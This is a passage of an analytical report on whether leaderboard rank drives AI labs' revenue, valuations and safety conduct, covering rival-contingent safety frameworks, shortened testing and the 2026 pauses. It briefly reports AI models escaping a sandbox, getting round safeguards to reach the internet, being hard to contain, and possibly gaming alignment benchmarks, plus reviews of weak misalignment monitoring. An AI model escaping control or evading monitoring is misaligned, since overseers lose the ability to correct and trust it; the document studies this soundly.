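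Hardly anyone has tested whether a benchmark record moves the share price of the company that set it. Synopticon Research's *Do Benchmark Breakthroughs Actually Matter?* (2026), an anonymous analysis of 392 records on 46 benchmarks, concludes that markets don't react. Yet its results show statistically significant effects in opposite directions. Google's shares rose by an average of 2.4% around its records, while Microsoft's shares, used as a proxy for OpenAI's, fell by an average of 1.3% around OpenAI's records.

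Neither figure is reliable. OpenAI set its 169 records within about three years, and the analysis follows each one for 13 trading days, so the average trading day is counted almost three times. Treating these overlapping periods as separate events makes chance movements look significant. Four Microsoft records have exactly the same return, which suggests that one release was counted four times. Records also usually coincide with the release of a new model, whose price and features may matter more to investors than its score.

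### Valuations and Anthropic's filing

Anthropic's valuation rose from $380 billion in February 2026 to $965 billion about four months later, while its Claude models did very well on Arena. Its quarterly revenue was also on course to more than double, which would have attracted investors whatever its rank.

Investment analysts cite rankings. PitchBook (2026), a research firm that covers private companies, noted that Claude Opus 4.8 led the coding test SWE-bench Pro with 69.2%, ahead of GPT-5.5 with 58.6%. But its analysts thought Anthropic's protection from competitors was Claude Code, a coding tool that customers had built deeply into their own systems, and wrote that "the moat is not the benchmark". A leading score may still have helped Anthropic win those customers.

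According to *Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026), Anthropic acknowledges in the documents for its planned IPO that its success depends largely on developing the best frontier intelligence, and that customers can reduce their usage fairly quickly. *Post-Noise Notes on the Anthropic S-1* (Kedrosky, 2026) reports that customers who pay by usage brought in about 80% of the company's revenue in the first half of 2026. These customers can move work to a rival without waiting for a subscription to end. The warning concerns capability rather than leaderboard position, though, and it appears in a list of risks more than 90 pages long. Companies list almost anything that might go wrong in such documents.

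The next quarter's results offer a rough check. *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026) reports revenue of $17 billion, slower growth and an operating loss. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts growth at about 45% over three months and links the slowdown to a period when Anthropic's models were weaker relative to competitors' models. Users disliked several versions of Claude Opus, including 4.8, while OpenAI's Astra impressed people. Customers may also have used less AI over the summer.

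If Mowshowitz is right, customers penalized Anthropic because its models had fallen behind in actual use, even though one of the models they disliked had led a respected coding benchmark a few months earlier. In mid-July, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 was one of only two models that scored above Kimi K3 on the Intelligence Index. These high scores did not prevent Anthropic's slowdown. The penalty was mild, since Anthropic still grew by 45% in a quarter, which few companies of any size do.

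Some investors may be betting on a race with one lasting winner, like the one in *Racing to the Precipice*. Mowshowitz reads the filing as claiming that Anthropic will lose to its rivals unless it succeeds in getting AI to improve itself. In such a race, monthly changes on a leaderboard would matter only as hints about who was ahead. But investors could justify the $965 billion valuation, about 14 times annualized third-quarter revenue, without believing in such a race if they expected several more years of rapid growth.

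### Arena's customers and bets on first place

Arena announced $100 million of funding in May 2025 and another $150 million in January 2026, at a valuation of $1.7 billion. By the end of 2025, a few months after it began selling evaluations, it reported annualized sales of about $30 million.

These sales show that labs and other companies want feedback from Arena's voters. But Arena sells evaluations, not places on the leaderboard, so its sales don't measure how much a high rank is worth. A lab might buy an evaluation to learn why users dislike its model's answers. Even if labs bought everything Arena sold, they would spend very little compared with the $17 billion that Anthropic alone earned in one quarter.

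Polymarket, a site for betting on future events, has also let users bet on which company will have the top model on Arena at the end of a month. The winnings go to the bettors, so these markets don't reward labs directly. They might make the leaderboard less trustworthy, since a bettor could profit from rigging votes or from knowing about an unreleased model.

Betting markets on which company will lead a leaderboard could help researchers find out whether investors reward rank. Share prices respond to surprises, so if bettors already give Google a 90% chance of leading at the end of the month, its shares may not move when it does, even if first place is valuable. A study could use the odds to identify the months when the leader was a surprise. No published study appears to have done this.

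### What customers pay for

Businesses seem to care mainly about whether AI helps them at a reasonable cost. Futurum Group's *Will Anthropic's Draft S-1 Ignite a New Phase* reports a survey of 820 decision makers in the first half of 2026, in which the leading measures of success were productivity (55%) and cost reduction (51%). In another survey, described in Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026), the consulting firm Bain found that 40% of nearly 1,000 companies had cut their costs by less than 10% with AI.

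A company may choose a supplier by different criteria from those it later uses to measure success. For example, a manager might use a leaderboard to pick three models to try, then buy the one that saves the most money. A survey of how companies measure success would miss the leaderboard's influence on the shortlist.

Data on actual use avoid this problem, at least for OpenRouter users. Borri and colleagues found that 70% of its accounts used models from at least two providers, and the average account used more than five models. These customers evidently don't give all their work to the leader. But OpenRouter handles only about 2% of global AI use and attracts people who like to compare models. Companies that have built one lab's tools into their software probably switch less often.

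Customers on OpenRouter seemed willing to pay a great deal for the best models. Taboga cites a study in which closed models handled about 80% of the tokens on OpenRouter between May and September 2025. The closed models cost $1.86 per million tokens on average, compared with $0.23 for open-weight models, which reached about 90% of their performance. Some customers may have needed the extra performance, and others may have been paying for reliability or avoiding the trouble of switching.

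Use of cheaper models then grew quickly. The table gives Taboga's estimates of weekly use in trillions of tokens. The four leading American labs are Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI, and the last column includes their open-weight models.

| Week beginning | Closed models from the four labs | Their share | All other models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 January 2025 | 0.34 | 64% | 0.19 |
| 19 January 2026 | 4.61 | 62% | 2.88 |
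| 20 July 2026 | 13.19 | 23% | 44.81 |

In the first half of 2026, use of the four labs' closed models nearly tripled, but use of all other models grew almost sixteenfold. Customers were willing to use models that weren't at the top of the rankings. Taboga mentions a startup, Lindy, that reportedly moved all its traffic from Claude to DeepSeek to save several million dollars.

The drop from 62% to 23% overstates the leading labs' losses because it measures tokens, not spending. If prices had stayed at their 2025 averages and all the other models were open-weight, 23% of the tokens would still have accounted for about 70% of the spending. Customers may have given more of their routine work to cheap models and kept the expensive ones for harder tasks.

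Amazon is pursuing customers with routine work. In December 2026 it released Ergo, an open-weight model that passed 65% of the tasks on Amazon's own coding test, compared with 85% for Claude Opus 5.5, at a tenth of the cost, according to The Rundown AI, a technology newsletter. Which model is the better buy depends on how much it costs to fix the failures. Suppose that one attempt costs $1 with Claude and $0.10 with Ergo, and that a person has to fix every failed task. Ergo is then cheaper overall if a fix costs less than $4.50, and Claude is cheaper if it costs more. The comparison depends on the size of the gap in capability, not on the models' ranks.

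Amazon expects to sell Ergo even though the model doesn't lead, but it is too new to tell whether customers will buy it. Amazon also pitched it as an American alternative to Chinese open-weight models, a comparison with fewer competitors. A lab that can't come first overall can still try to come first in a smaller category, as Hays and colleagues assume. OpenAI did something similar in 2025 when it released open-weight models that were plainly weaker than its closed ones.

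### Press coverage

The press could reward rank by giving the leader more attention. In mutual funds, Brown, Harlow and Starks linked the growing coverage of rankings to greater risk-taking by managers who were behind. No published content analysis seems to measure how often reports on a new AI model give its rank, or whether the top model gets more coverage than the second. Reiter says a journalist stressed to him that the media and investors want numbers that are easy to interpret. That would favour rankings, but it is one person's remark.

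Four recent articles covered varied subjects, and none led with a leaderboard. Mills opened with Anthropic's warnings about danger to humanity, while Nolan's headline for Fortune was about slowing growth and rising costs. In June, Axios wrote about customers' worries over their AI bills. The Rundown AI's headline for Ergo emphasized that the model was fast and cheap. However, three of the articles concern a company's finances, where rank is least likely to be news, and four articles are far too few to represent the press. A proper study would collect every report on several dozen releases from the same outlets and compare the coverage of models that had similar scores but different ranks.

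### Consequences inside labs

The shake-up at Meta after Llama 4 is probably the closest parallel to a fund manager losing his job. Yann LeCun told the Financial Times that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, lost confidence in everyone involved and sidelined the company's generative AI group. In June 2025 Meta agreed to invest $14.3 billion in Scale AI, a company that prepares training data, and hired its head, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new AI lab.

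Low rank can't have been the only cause, because the version of Llama 4 that Meta tuned for Arena's voters had come second there. If rank had been what mattered to Zuckerberg, the group should have been in good standing with him at release. He seems to have punished the group for a disappointing model and for the embarrassment over its Arena score. LeCun, who had fallen out with the company, may also have made the break sound cleaner than it was.

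OpenAI's reaction to Gemini 3 is better evidence that rank itself matters to a lab's leaders. Google released the model on 18 November 2025, and it took first place on Arena. About two weeks later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, declared a "code red" in a memo to staff. OpenAI put off work on advertising and on shopping and health agents so that more people could improve ChatGPT. The Information, a technology news site, reported that one aim of the memo was to get people to prefer OpenAI's models to competitors', including in public rankings such as Arena's.

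The memo's goals also included a faster and more reliable ChatGPT, and Google's Gemini app was gaining users at the time, so OpenAI had reasons to worry besides Arena. A rival's success had an immediate effect on some staff, who had to drop their projects, but the reports don't describe any dismissals.

These two cases became famous because the companies reacted strongly. Other labs may have released mediocre models and changed nothing, but few journalists would have reported it. Chevalier and Ellison could estimate a fund manager's risk of dismissal because their records also included managers who did badly and kept their jobs. No comparable record exists for the heads of AI research groups.

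Investors also have less power over some labs' leaders than a fund company has over its managers. According to Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company owned by the founders will hold 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, and a separate trust will choose most of the directors. Shareholders who dislike the lab's leaderboard position can sell their shares, which makes it harder for the lab to raise money, but they can't easily replace its chief executive.

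### A prize for first place or a penalty for lagging

Kimi K3 ranked third on the Intelligence Index and was not especially cheap, yet Moonshot AI had to stop accepting new subscriptions for a time because it couldn't serve everyone who wanted one. This is evidence against an extreme version of the idea that the top lab earns much more than the lab just below it, even when their models are almost equally good. However, Kimi K3 was first among open-weight models, so there may still be a smaller reward for leading that category.

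More of the evidence fits a penalty for lagging. Zhipu's shares fell when a stronger open-weight rival appeared, Meta reorganized after a disappointing model, and Anthropic's growth slowed when users preferred other models. All three labs seem to have suffered because their models had become less attractive, and a fall in rank was at most part of the reason. The penalty also varied widely. Companies with other sources of income, such as Alibaba, were hardly affected by Kimi K3, and customers who wanted cheap models kept buying ones that had never been near the top.

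Labs therefore probably differ in what they gain or lose from a change in rank. A lab that depends on one model and has to keep raising money has a lot to lose by falling behind, and the economic models predict that it will be cautious if its position is still respectable. A company with other income can risk trying something unusual or aim at a cheaper part of the market. A lab whose leaders believe that one company will win the whole race may act as if there were a prize for first place, even if customers offer no such prize today.

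Near-ties on Arena could provide a better test of whether rank itself brings in business. After 10,000 votes each, two equally good models typically differ by about 5 points through chance, so if two labs' models end up 2 points apart, their order is close to random. Researchers could collect many such pairs and compare how much business each model gained in the following weeks, allowing for differences in price. If the models that came first regularly gained more, the rank must have helped, because the two models in each pair were practically equal in quality. Arena publishes the ratings, and OpenRouter already records use by model and day. The leading labs' scores have been moving closer together, so there should be more such pairs over time.

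## How labs' safety commitments and conduct respond to rivals

A lab that fears falling behind can weaken its safety promises, break them, or test less than it used to. Outsiders can check some of this because the largest labs publish their promises, and journalists, former staff and independent evaluators have described what the labs do in practice.

### Promises with an exception for rivals

In a frontier safety framework, a lab lists the dangerous abilities it will test for, such as helping an amateur make a biological weapon, and the safeguards it will have ready if a model has them. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, compares these frameworks in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*. One of the common elements it lists is a commitment to halt development if a model has the dangerous abilities before the safeguards are ready. This commitment is an absolute safety goal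 unless the lab makes an exception based on what its rivals do.

Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not release a model with a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risk, and at the "Critical" level it needs safeguards during development too. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework*, published on 15 April 2025, OpenAI added that "we may adjust our requirements" if another frontier developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Before doing so, OpenAI would confirm that the risks had really changed and that its adjustment wouldn't meaningfully add to them. It would also announce the change and keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

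Google DeepMind had made a similar point in February 2025, in a new version of its Frontier Safety Framework. It argued that some safeguards do society little good unless all relevant developers adopt them, and said that whether it adopted them might depend on whether others did.

Anthropic has changed its policy the most. In September 2023 it promised not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without measures to keep the risks "below acceptable levels", according to Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025). Even that version had a footnote allowing Anthropic to lower its safeguards if a rival passed a danger threshold without equivalent ones. On 24 February 2026 the company rewrote the policy and made that exception central. Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.4, took effect on 8 July and separates what the company plans to do regardless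 of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. Anthropic writes of the industry-wide measures that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

An appendix sets out what Anthropic will do in three situations, which mostly involve "highly capable" models. These are, roughly, models that could replace all of Anthropic's researchers at no more than five times the cost, or double the pace of AI progress.

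| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has or will soon have such a model, and clearly no competitor will soon have one | Delay until it can strongly argue that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model clearly has strong safeguards | Match or exceed their safeguards, and delay if necessary |
| A competitor has a better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay |

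The table doesn't cover the case that worries people most, in which one competitor has a highly capable model and poor safeguards. Anthropic says it would "strongly consider" pausing even in cases the appendix doesn't cover, but it doesn't promise to. Its duty to delay therefore ends if even one rival is careless or catches up. *Racing to the Precipice* describes a similar effect of competition, in which a leader can take only as many safety precautions as its lead allows.

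These clauses depend on what rivals build and how well they protect it. None mentions a leaderboard, so a lab could fall from first to fifth on Arena without triggering any of them.

### Does one lab's restraint lower the total risk?

Anthropic says it made the change because the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if one lab paused while others went ahead without strong safeguards, those others would set the pace and the lab that paused would lose its chance to do safety research on the best models. Anthropic says this situation hasn't arisen yet but looks likely enough to prepare for. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that an Anthropic executive told Time that unilateral commitments made little sense "if competitors are blazing ahead", and that the head of Google DeepMind had expressed similar concerns.

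The argument is partly right about speed. If the leading lab is three months ahead and pauses for six, the most advanced AI in the world arrives at most three months later than it would have, because the rival is in front after that. If the second-placed lab pauses instead, the frontier doesn't slow down at all.

A lab also adds danger of its own, and how much depends on the kind of risk. A terrorist who wants help with a weapon needs only one unprotected model. If a rival has already released one, a second model that is no more capable may add little danger. Loss of control is different because each lab's model could go wrong independently. Suppose five labs each have a model with a 2% chance a year of escaping with disastrous results. The chance that at least one does so is almost 10% a year, yet each lab could correctly say that most of the risk came from the others.

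The main objection is that a safety standard tied to rivals can weaken when theirs do, as in the earlier example of two labs that both halved their testing. If a third lab then tests even less, the other two may cut their testing again. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent this if the company applies it strictly. But OpenAI's leaders make the final decision, and they have the most to gain from a quick release.

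Anthropic uses disclosure to guard against self-serving judgements. If a decision relies heavily on the argument that its rivals are dangerous anyway, the company must publish its reasoning and get approval from both its board and the trust that chooses most of the directors. It also promises to say when its models pose a significant risk in absolute terms, but it could still go ahead after doing so.

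Labs also loosen their rules for reasons unrelated to rivals. Anthropic (2026) admits on its policy's web page that it once finished a round of tests three days after its three-month deadline. It then extended the interval to six months because it thought the shorter one led to rushed work. In May 2025 it narrowed a security standard to exclude attacks by sophisticated insiders, eight days before it released Claude Opus 4, the first model it applied that standard to. Anthropic argued that theft by a few employees mattered little for the dangers in question. Both changes may have been sensible, but each rewrote a rule that the company was finding hard to meet.

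### Short tests and late reports

The best-known reports of shortened testing are about OpenAI. In July 2024 the Washington Post reported that the company had compressed its safety tests of GPT-4o into one week to meet a launch date. One employee told the paper, "We basically failed at the process." OpenAI said it hadn't cut corners but admitted that the launch had been stressful for its teams.

OpenAI launched GPT-4o on 13 May 2024, the day before Google's annual developer conference. In a lawsuit filed in August 2025, the parents of a teenager who had died by suicide alleged that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had brought the launch forward to get ahead of Google. If a court found this to be true, it would be an unusually direct link between a rival's schedule and shortened testing, although OpenAI would have been responding to a product announcement rather than a change on a leaderboard.

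In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI was giving staff and outside testers days to examine new models, down from months. People familiar with the process blamed competitive pressure. OpenAI replied that automated tests had made its evaluations more efficient. That is plausible for tests with a fixed list of questions, but less convincing for dangers that nobody has thought to look for. A person who had tested GPT-4, which OpenAI examined for six months, told the newspaper that some of its dangerous capabilities were discovered only after two months.

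Other labs have published their safety reports late. Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025, and the model immediately took first place on Arena. Its safety documentation followed about three weeks later. Google said the first release had been experimental, but people could already use the model. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 without a safety report and published one only in August. Dan Hendrycks, an adviser to the company, said that xAI had tested the model for dangerous capabilities. When a report is late, outsiders can't check the lab's tests while use of the model is spreading, though the delay doesn't prove that the lab skipped them.

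Labs have openly changed their release schedules because of competitors. After DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025, Altman wrote that OpenAI would "pull up some releases". An earlier release doesn't necessarily mean less testing, since a lab may have been holding back a finished model for commercial reasons.

Testing can also be thin for reasons other than haste. In June 2026, METR (2026) did what it called a preliminary evaluation of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 before its release, using 38 of METR's hardest software tasks. The model did so well that the tasks couldn't establish an upper limit on its abilities, and METR concluded that it needed harder ones. A longer test with the same tasks would not have helped much. METR still judged, partly from information Anthropic provided, that Mythos 5 probably couldn't fully automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks.

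These cases come from journalists, plaintiffs and critics, who look for failures. Nobody has kept a matching list of releases that a lab tested thoroughly and documented on time, so the cases can't show how common lapses are.

### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two of the leading labs publicly slowed down. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on 18 August, OpenAI attributed its slowdown to a security incident involving the AI company Hugging Face and to preliminary evidence that its coming model, Astra, might have reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI paused some frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, a sealed test environment.

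The pause appears to follow an absolute standard, because OpenAI's framework requires safeguards during development once a model reaches the Critical level, whatever rivals are doing. But the pause was short. OpenAI had planned it for two weeks, and had launched GPT-6 Astra by 11 September. Demand was so high that the company stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 plan, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026).

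OpenAI paused again from 20 September to 1 October, after a research model got round its safeguards and gained access to the internet. This time it stopped both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models. *Managing frontier AI risk*, which OpenAI published in November, describes the changes it has since made to its procedures. It now trains frontier models without live internet access, a central system can cut off a model's output within 35 seconds, and staff must complete a review before a model moves from research to internal use and another before it is released.

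The reviews involve safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power already have to produce them. A safety case must stand regardless of what rivals do, since the behaviour of a competitor's aircraft is no evidence that one's own is safe. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* still called them an "aspirational north star" and admitted that the company couldn't yet make them as rigorous for AI as they are for aircraft.

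Both of OpenAI's pauses followed an incident, but Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said on 30 November that his company's delay did not. Anthropic put off its next model's pre-training, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, until at least January. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, puts the delay at six weeks or more and reports that the company had reassigned dozens of technical staff to safety and security and was moving over 100 more. This is evidence against the neglect of safety that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts.

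News reports disagreed about what Anthropic had paused. Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*, describes a pause in general releases, while Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, describes a delay in training. A pause in releases could lower Anthropic's leaderboard rank immediately, but a delay in training would affect the leaderboards only when the postponed model was due to come out.

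Anthropic's shares rose by about 7% when the market opened after it announced the delay. Nolan also mentions rumours from the same weekend that the company had found a way to defeat encryption with AI, which may have excited some buyers. Still, the rise suggests that shareholders don't always insist on speed. The company had also just raised $81 billion by going public (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*), so it could afford a delay better than a lab that needed money by the spring.

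### Models kept back

In November 2026 Axios reported, in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release*, that Anthropic and OpenAI had models far more powerful than the ones they sold. These models had been hard to contain or control in internal tests, and many employees no longer believed their company could release them safely. OpenAI said its new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said it might hold back too, but that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe.

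The two companies evidently don't seek the highest possible public rank at every moment, because they don't release their best models as soon as they could. An older example is Anthropic's first Claude model, which the company has said it finished in the summer of 2022 and held back partly for fear of starting a race. OpenAI released ChatGPT that November and took the lead in the consumer market.

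A lab can have reasons other than safety to keep a model private. The model may cost too much to run for millions of customers, and OpenAI was already short of computing power in September. The lab may also want to stop rivals from training their models on the model's outputs.

Holding back a model from release does not end the race either. A lab can still use its strongest model to write code, run experiments and design the next model, and none of this work appears on a leaderboard. If the labs' leaders believe that the winner will be the first company whose AI can improve itself, internal use matters more to them than a place on Arena. The labs could then be racing hard even if the public ranking changed little.

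Under Amodei's plans, Anthropic will try out a 14-day wait between training a model that advances the frontier and using it for research on more capable ones. He would like a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days for the whole industry when a model is significantly more powerful. If a lab produced a new generation every 90 days and could do nothing useful during the wait, a 14-day wait would reduce its output from about four generations a year to three and a half, and a 90-day wait to two. In practice the lab would lose less, because it would carry on with its older models.

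### Low risk compared with what?

METR's review of Anthropic's safety argument shows how far a lab can be from an absolute safety case. Anthropic argued in its *Risk Report* (August 2026) that catastrophe from misalignment (models pursuing goals nobody intended) was unlikely. It claimed, among other things, that its models probably lacked a strong ability to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that its monitoring would probably prevent much of the harm if the company was wrong.

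Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes reviewed this argument for METR in October 2026, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that the risk in July had indeed been low, mainly because the models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version made them think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

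The review was fairly brief and relied only on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or black out parts of it. It did neither, and METR says its conclusions did not change.

If a lab's best reason for thinking its model safe is that the model is weak, the work that raises the lab's leaderboard rank also undermines that reason. Suppose a model is too poor at planning to sabotage anything unnoticed. It is safe even if the lab monitors it carelessly. Its successor plans better and ranks a few places higher, and the lab's safety now depends on the monitoring it had neglected.

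METR found signs of this a few weeks later. Its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but said it was plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold for automating AI research.

Comparing labs with each other wouldn't have revealed either problem. Even if Anthropic had the best monitoring in the industry, METR's criticism would stand. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz similarly writes in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026) that one can be the best of the alternatives and still "insufficient to meet the moment".

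Absolute standards are also hard to apply, because nobody knows how to measure what they require. Cotra (2026) points out in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that researchers have no settled way to test whether a powerful AI would try to escape human control. Companies report results on alignment benchmarks, but their training may simply have taught the models to do well on them. Such ambiguous evidence makes it easier for a lab under pressure to persuade itself that it has met a standard.

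### What staff say

Several people who left the labs blame competition. Jan Leike, who helped lead OpenAI's research on controlling superhuman AI, resigned in May 2024 and wrote that "safety culture and processes have taken a backseat to shiny products". Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in 2026 and warned that the race between developers threatened humanity, according to The Monopoly Problem (2026), in *Antitrust and AI's Threat to Humanity*.

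Calvin French-Owen, an engineer who left OpenAI in 2025, gave a more favourable account. He wrote that many people there worked on safety, though more on practical dangers such as abuse and self-harm than on theoretical ones. He also repeated a friend's joke that the company ran on "twitter vibes", which suggests that staff cared a good deal about public attention.

Amodei argues that competition can improve safety, which he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he says he asks new employees who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. Once a few have done so, he says, those companies nearly always become more interested in the practice. He concedes that this works best for a leading lab, and that leading also speeds up the field. Amodei has an interest in this theory because he heads Anthropic, which benefits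 from it.

All of this testimony is subject to selection bias. People who resign in protest are unhappier than those who stay, and current staff often own shares in their employer. Leike complained about products and Coxon about the race in general, but neither said that a leaderboard had caused anyone to skip a test.

### Is rank the cause?

If rank drives unsafe behaviour, lapses should be more common when a lab has just lost its place. But counting lapses near rivals' releases would prove little, because in the earlier example of five labs, about two-thirds of releases fell within a week of a rival's by chance. If a researcher found ten lapses, chance alone would put nine or more of them that close to a rival's release more than 10% of the time.

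A better study would compare releases from the same lab, so that lasting differences between labs wouldn't affect the result. For each model, it would record how many days the lab spent on safety tests and whether a rival had overtaken the lab in the weeks before. It could again use near-ties on Arena to separate the effect of rank from that of real competition. But labs rarely publish how long they test, so there isn't enough public data for such a study.

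It is also hard to tell whether labs that care less about leaderboards behave better. The number of unreleased models a lab tested on Arena in early 2025 is a rough sign of its interest. Google tested ten variants there shortly before it released Gemini 2.5 Pro without its safety documentation, which fits the idea that labs more interested in leaderboards behave worse. But Cohere had tested two to three times as many models as xAI, which released Grok 4 without a report. There are too few labs to settle the question, and they also differ in size, wealth and management.

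The labs themselves put more weight on pressures other than leaderboard rank. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, describe competition as partly commercial and partly national. Amodei's main objection to stopping altogether is that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. This pressure would exist without leaderboards. Revenue explains the GPT-4o launch at least as well as rank does, because OpenAI was competing with Google for users. Rank can still add to these pressures, since customers, recruits and officials may use it to judge who is ahead.

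Competition for researchers could either help or harm safety. Researchers who want to work on the best model will prefer the leading lab, which rewards speed, but those who are afraid of what the model might do will prefer a careful lab. Anthropic moved more than a hundred people to safety work while former employees were publicly criticizing it, and may have done so to keep its remaining staff.

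### Asking for a shared rule

Schelling's hockey players might have welcomed a rule that made everyone wear a helmet, and in 2026 the heads of two labs began to ask for something similar. At a staff meeting in September, Altman raised the idea of a voluntary pause coordinated with rivals, Siddiqui reports. According to *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's, and Altman soon conformed to this higher standard by saying that OpenAI would do the same.

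Agreements to slow down are harder to make, because competitors who jointly restrict what they produce may break antitrust law. Amodei has asked the US government for a waiver. Without one, each lab can only announce its own restraint and hope that others follow.

On 30 November OpenAI proposed that labs be required to show that their safeguards are adequate each time their models reach an agreed level of capability. *OpenAI proposes shared safety checks before labs build more capable AI* (2026) explains that the company wants to judge capability partly by perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text, and has published how its own scores have changed. A better score would then bring a lab extra obligations as well as prestige. A lab that wanted to avoid the obligations would have a reason to make its model look weaker than it was, so the test would need to prevent labs from understating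 capability as well as overstating it.

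## Scoring and ranking labs on safety

If labs neglect safety because leaderboards measure only capability, one remedy is to score safety too. Several organizations now grade labs on how they handle safety, and researchers have built dozens of safety benchmarks for models. Either could give labs a reason to compete on safety, but a poor measure might only reward paperwork, or capability, which leaderboards already reward.

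### Grades for nine companies

The best-known rating is the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026). The institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology, has published four editions since 2024. The latest, from July 2026, rates nine companies on 37 indicators in six domains. Most indicators concern the company, such as whether it tests for dangerous abilities, how it treats whistleblowers and how it has tried to influence AI laws. Some concern its models, such as their scores on safety benchmarks.

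The institute's staff collected evidence from public documents and a 35-question survey of the companies. Seven outside experts then gave letter grades in the domains they knew best, and each decided how much weight an indicator deserved. A company's overall score is the average of its six domain scores, on a scale where an A is 4.0, a C is 2.0 and an F is 0. The experts graded against absolute standards, so all nine companies could have earned an A. None came close:

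| Company | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | D | D+ | 1.32 |
| Z.ai (Zhipu AI) | D | D- | 0.88 |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | D- | 0.87 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | D | F | 0.47 |
| Mistral | not graded | F | 0.33 |

The first edition graded six companies. Anthropic got a C and the other five got a D+ or lower, according to *"Future of Life Institute" AI Company Safety Assessment Report 2024*, a forum post that quotes the magazine IEEE Spectrum. The best grade has therefore risen by one step since 2024.

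A company's rank can rise even if its grade doesn't. Alibaba Cloud had the lowest grade of the eight companies in winter 2025. It got the same grade in summer 2026 but rose to sixth place because xAI and DeepSeek fell below it.

Small differences in the scores mean little. OpenAI missed a C+ by 0.02 points, and Z.ai beat Alibaba Cloud by 0.01. The institute keeps the experts' individual grades confidential, so outsiders can't calculate a margin of error like the rank spread that Arena publishes. A company's grade could also change in 2026 even if its conduct didn't, because one of the seven experts was new and the institute had added indicators for serious incidents and military use.

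Averaging the domains lets companies make up for a weakness in one with strength in another. Raising an information-sharing grade from D to B would add a third of a point to a company's overall score, as much as going from F to C in existential safety, which covers plans for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. No company got more than a D+ in existential safety. Improving information sharing is surely easier, since it includes answering the institute's survey and signing public commitments.

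Capability also affects which companies are graded, because the institute chose them partly by their Arena rankings in April 2026. Moonshot AI, whose Kimi K3 reached third place on the Intelligence Index in July, was not among the nine it chose.

Stanford's Foundation Model Transparency Index works more like a checklist, with researchers awarding a point for each item that a company discloses. In Stanford CRFM's *Google Transparency Report*, for instance, Google earned a point for naming its web crawler and explaining how website owners can keep it out. Anyone can check a point like that, whereas an expert's C+ is a matter of judgement. But because the points are for disclosure, a company could also earn one by openly describing a bad practice. The Future of Life Institute, by contrast, acknowledges that it often can't tell whether a company has poor safety practices or just doesn't publish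 them.

### A race to the top?

The Future of Life Institute hopes that making safety practices visible and comparable will put companies under "reputational pressure to meet higher standards". This resembles Dario Amodei's argument for a race to the top. If customers, recruits or officials prefer a lab with a better grade, that lab gains from its safety work, and its rivals have a reason to do the same.

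Companies respond to the index in small ways. *AI Company Safety Practices Fall Short of Public Commitments* (Cumming, 2025) reports that five leading companies answered the survey for the first time in winter 2025. Five of nine answered in 2026, though xAI stopped. Answering is one of the 37 indicators, so a company can improve its grade this way without changing how it builds models. Five companies, including Meta and xAI, also published or updated fuller safety frameworks before the 2026 edition, but the institute connects this with approaching legal deadlines in the United States and Europe. None of these changes is evidence that a lab tested a model for longer, or released it later, to get a better grade.

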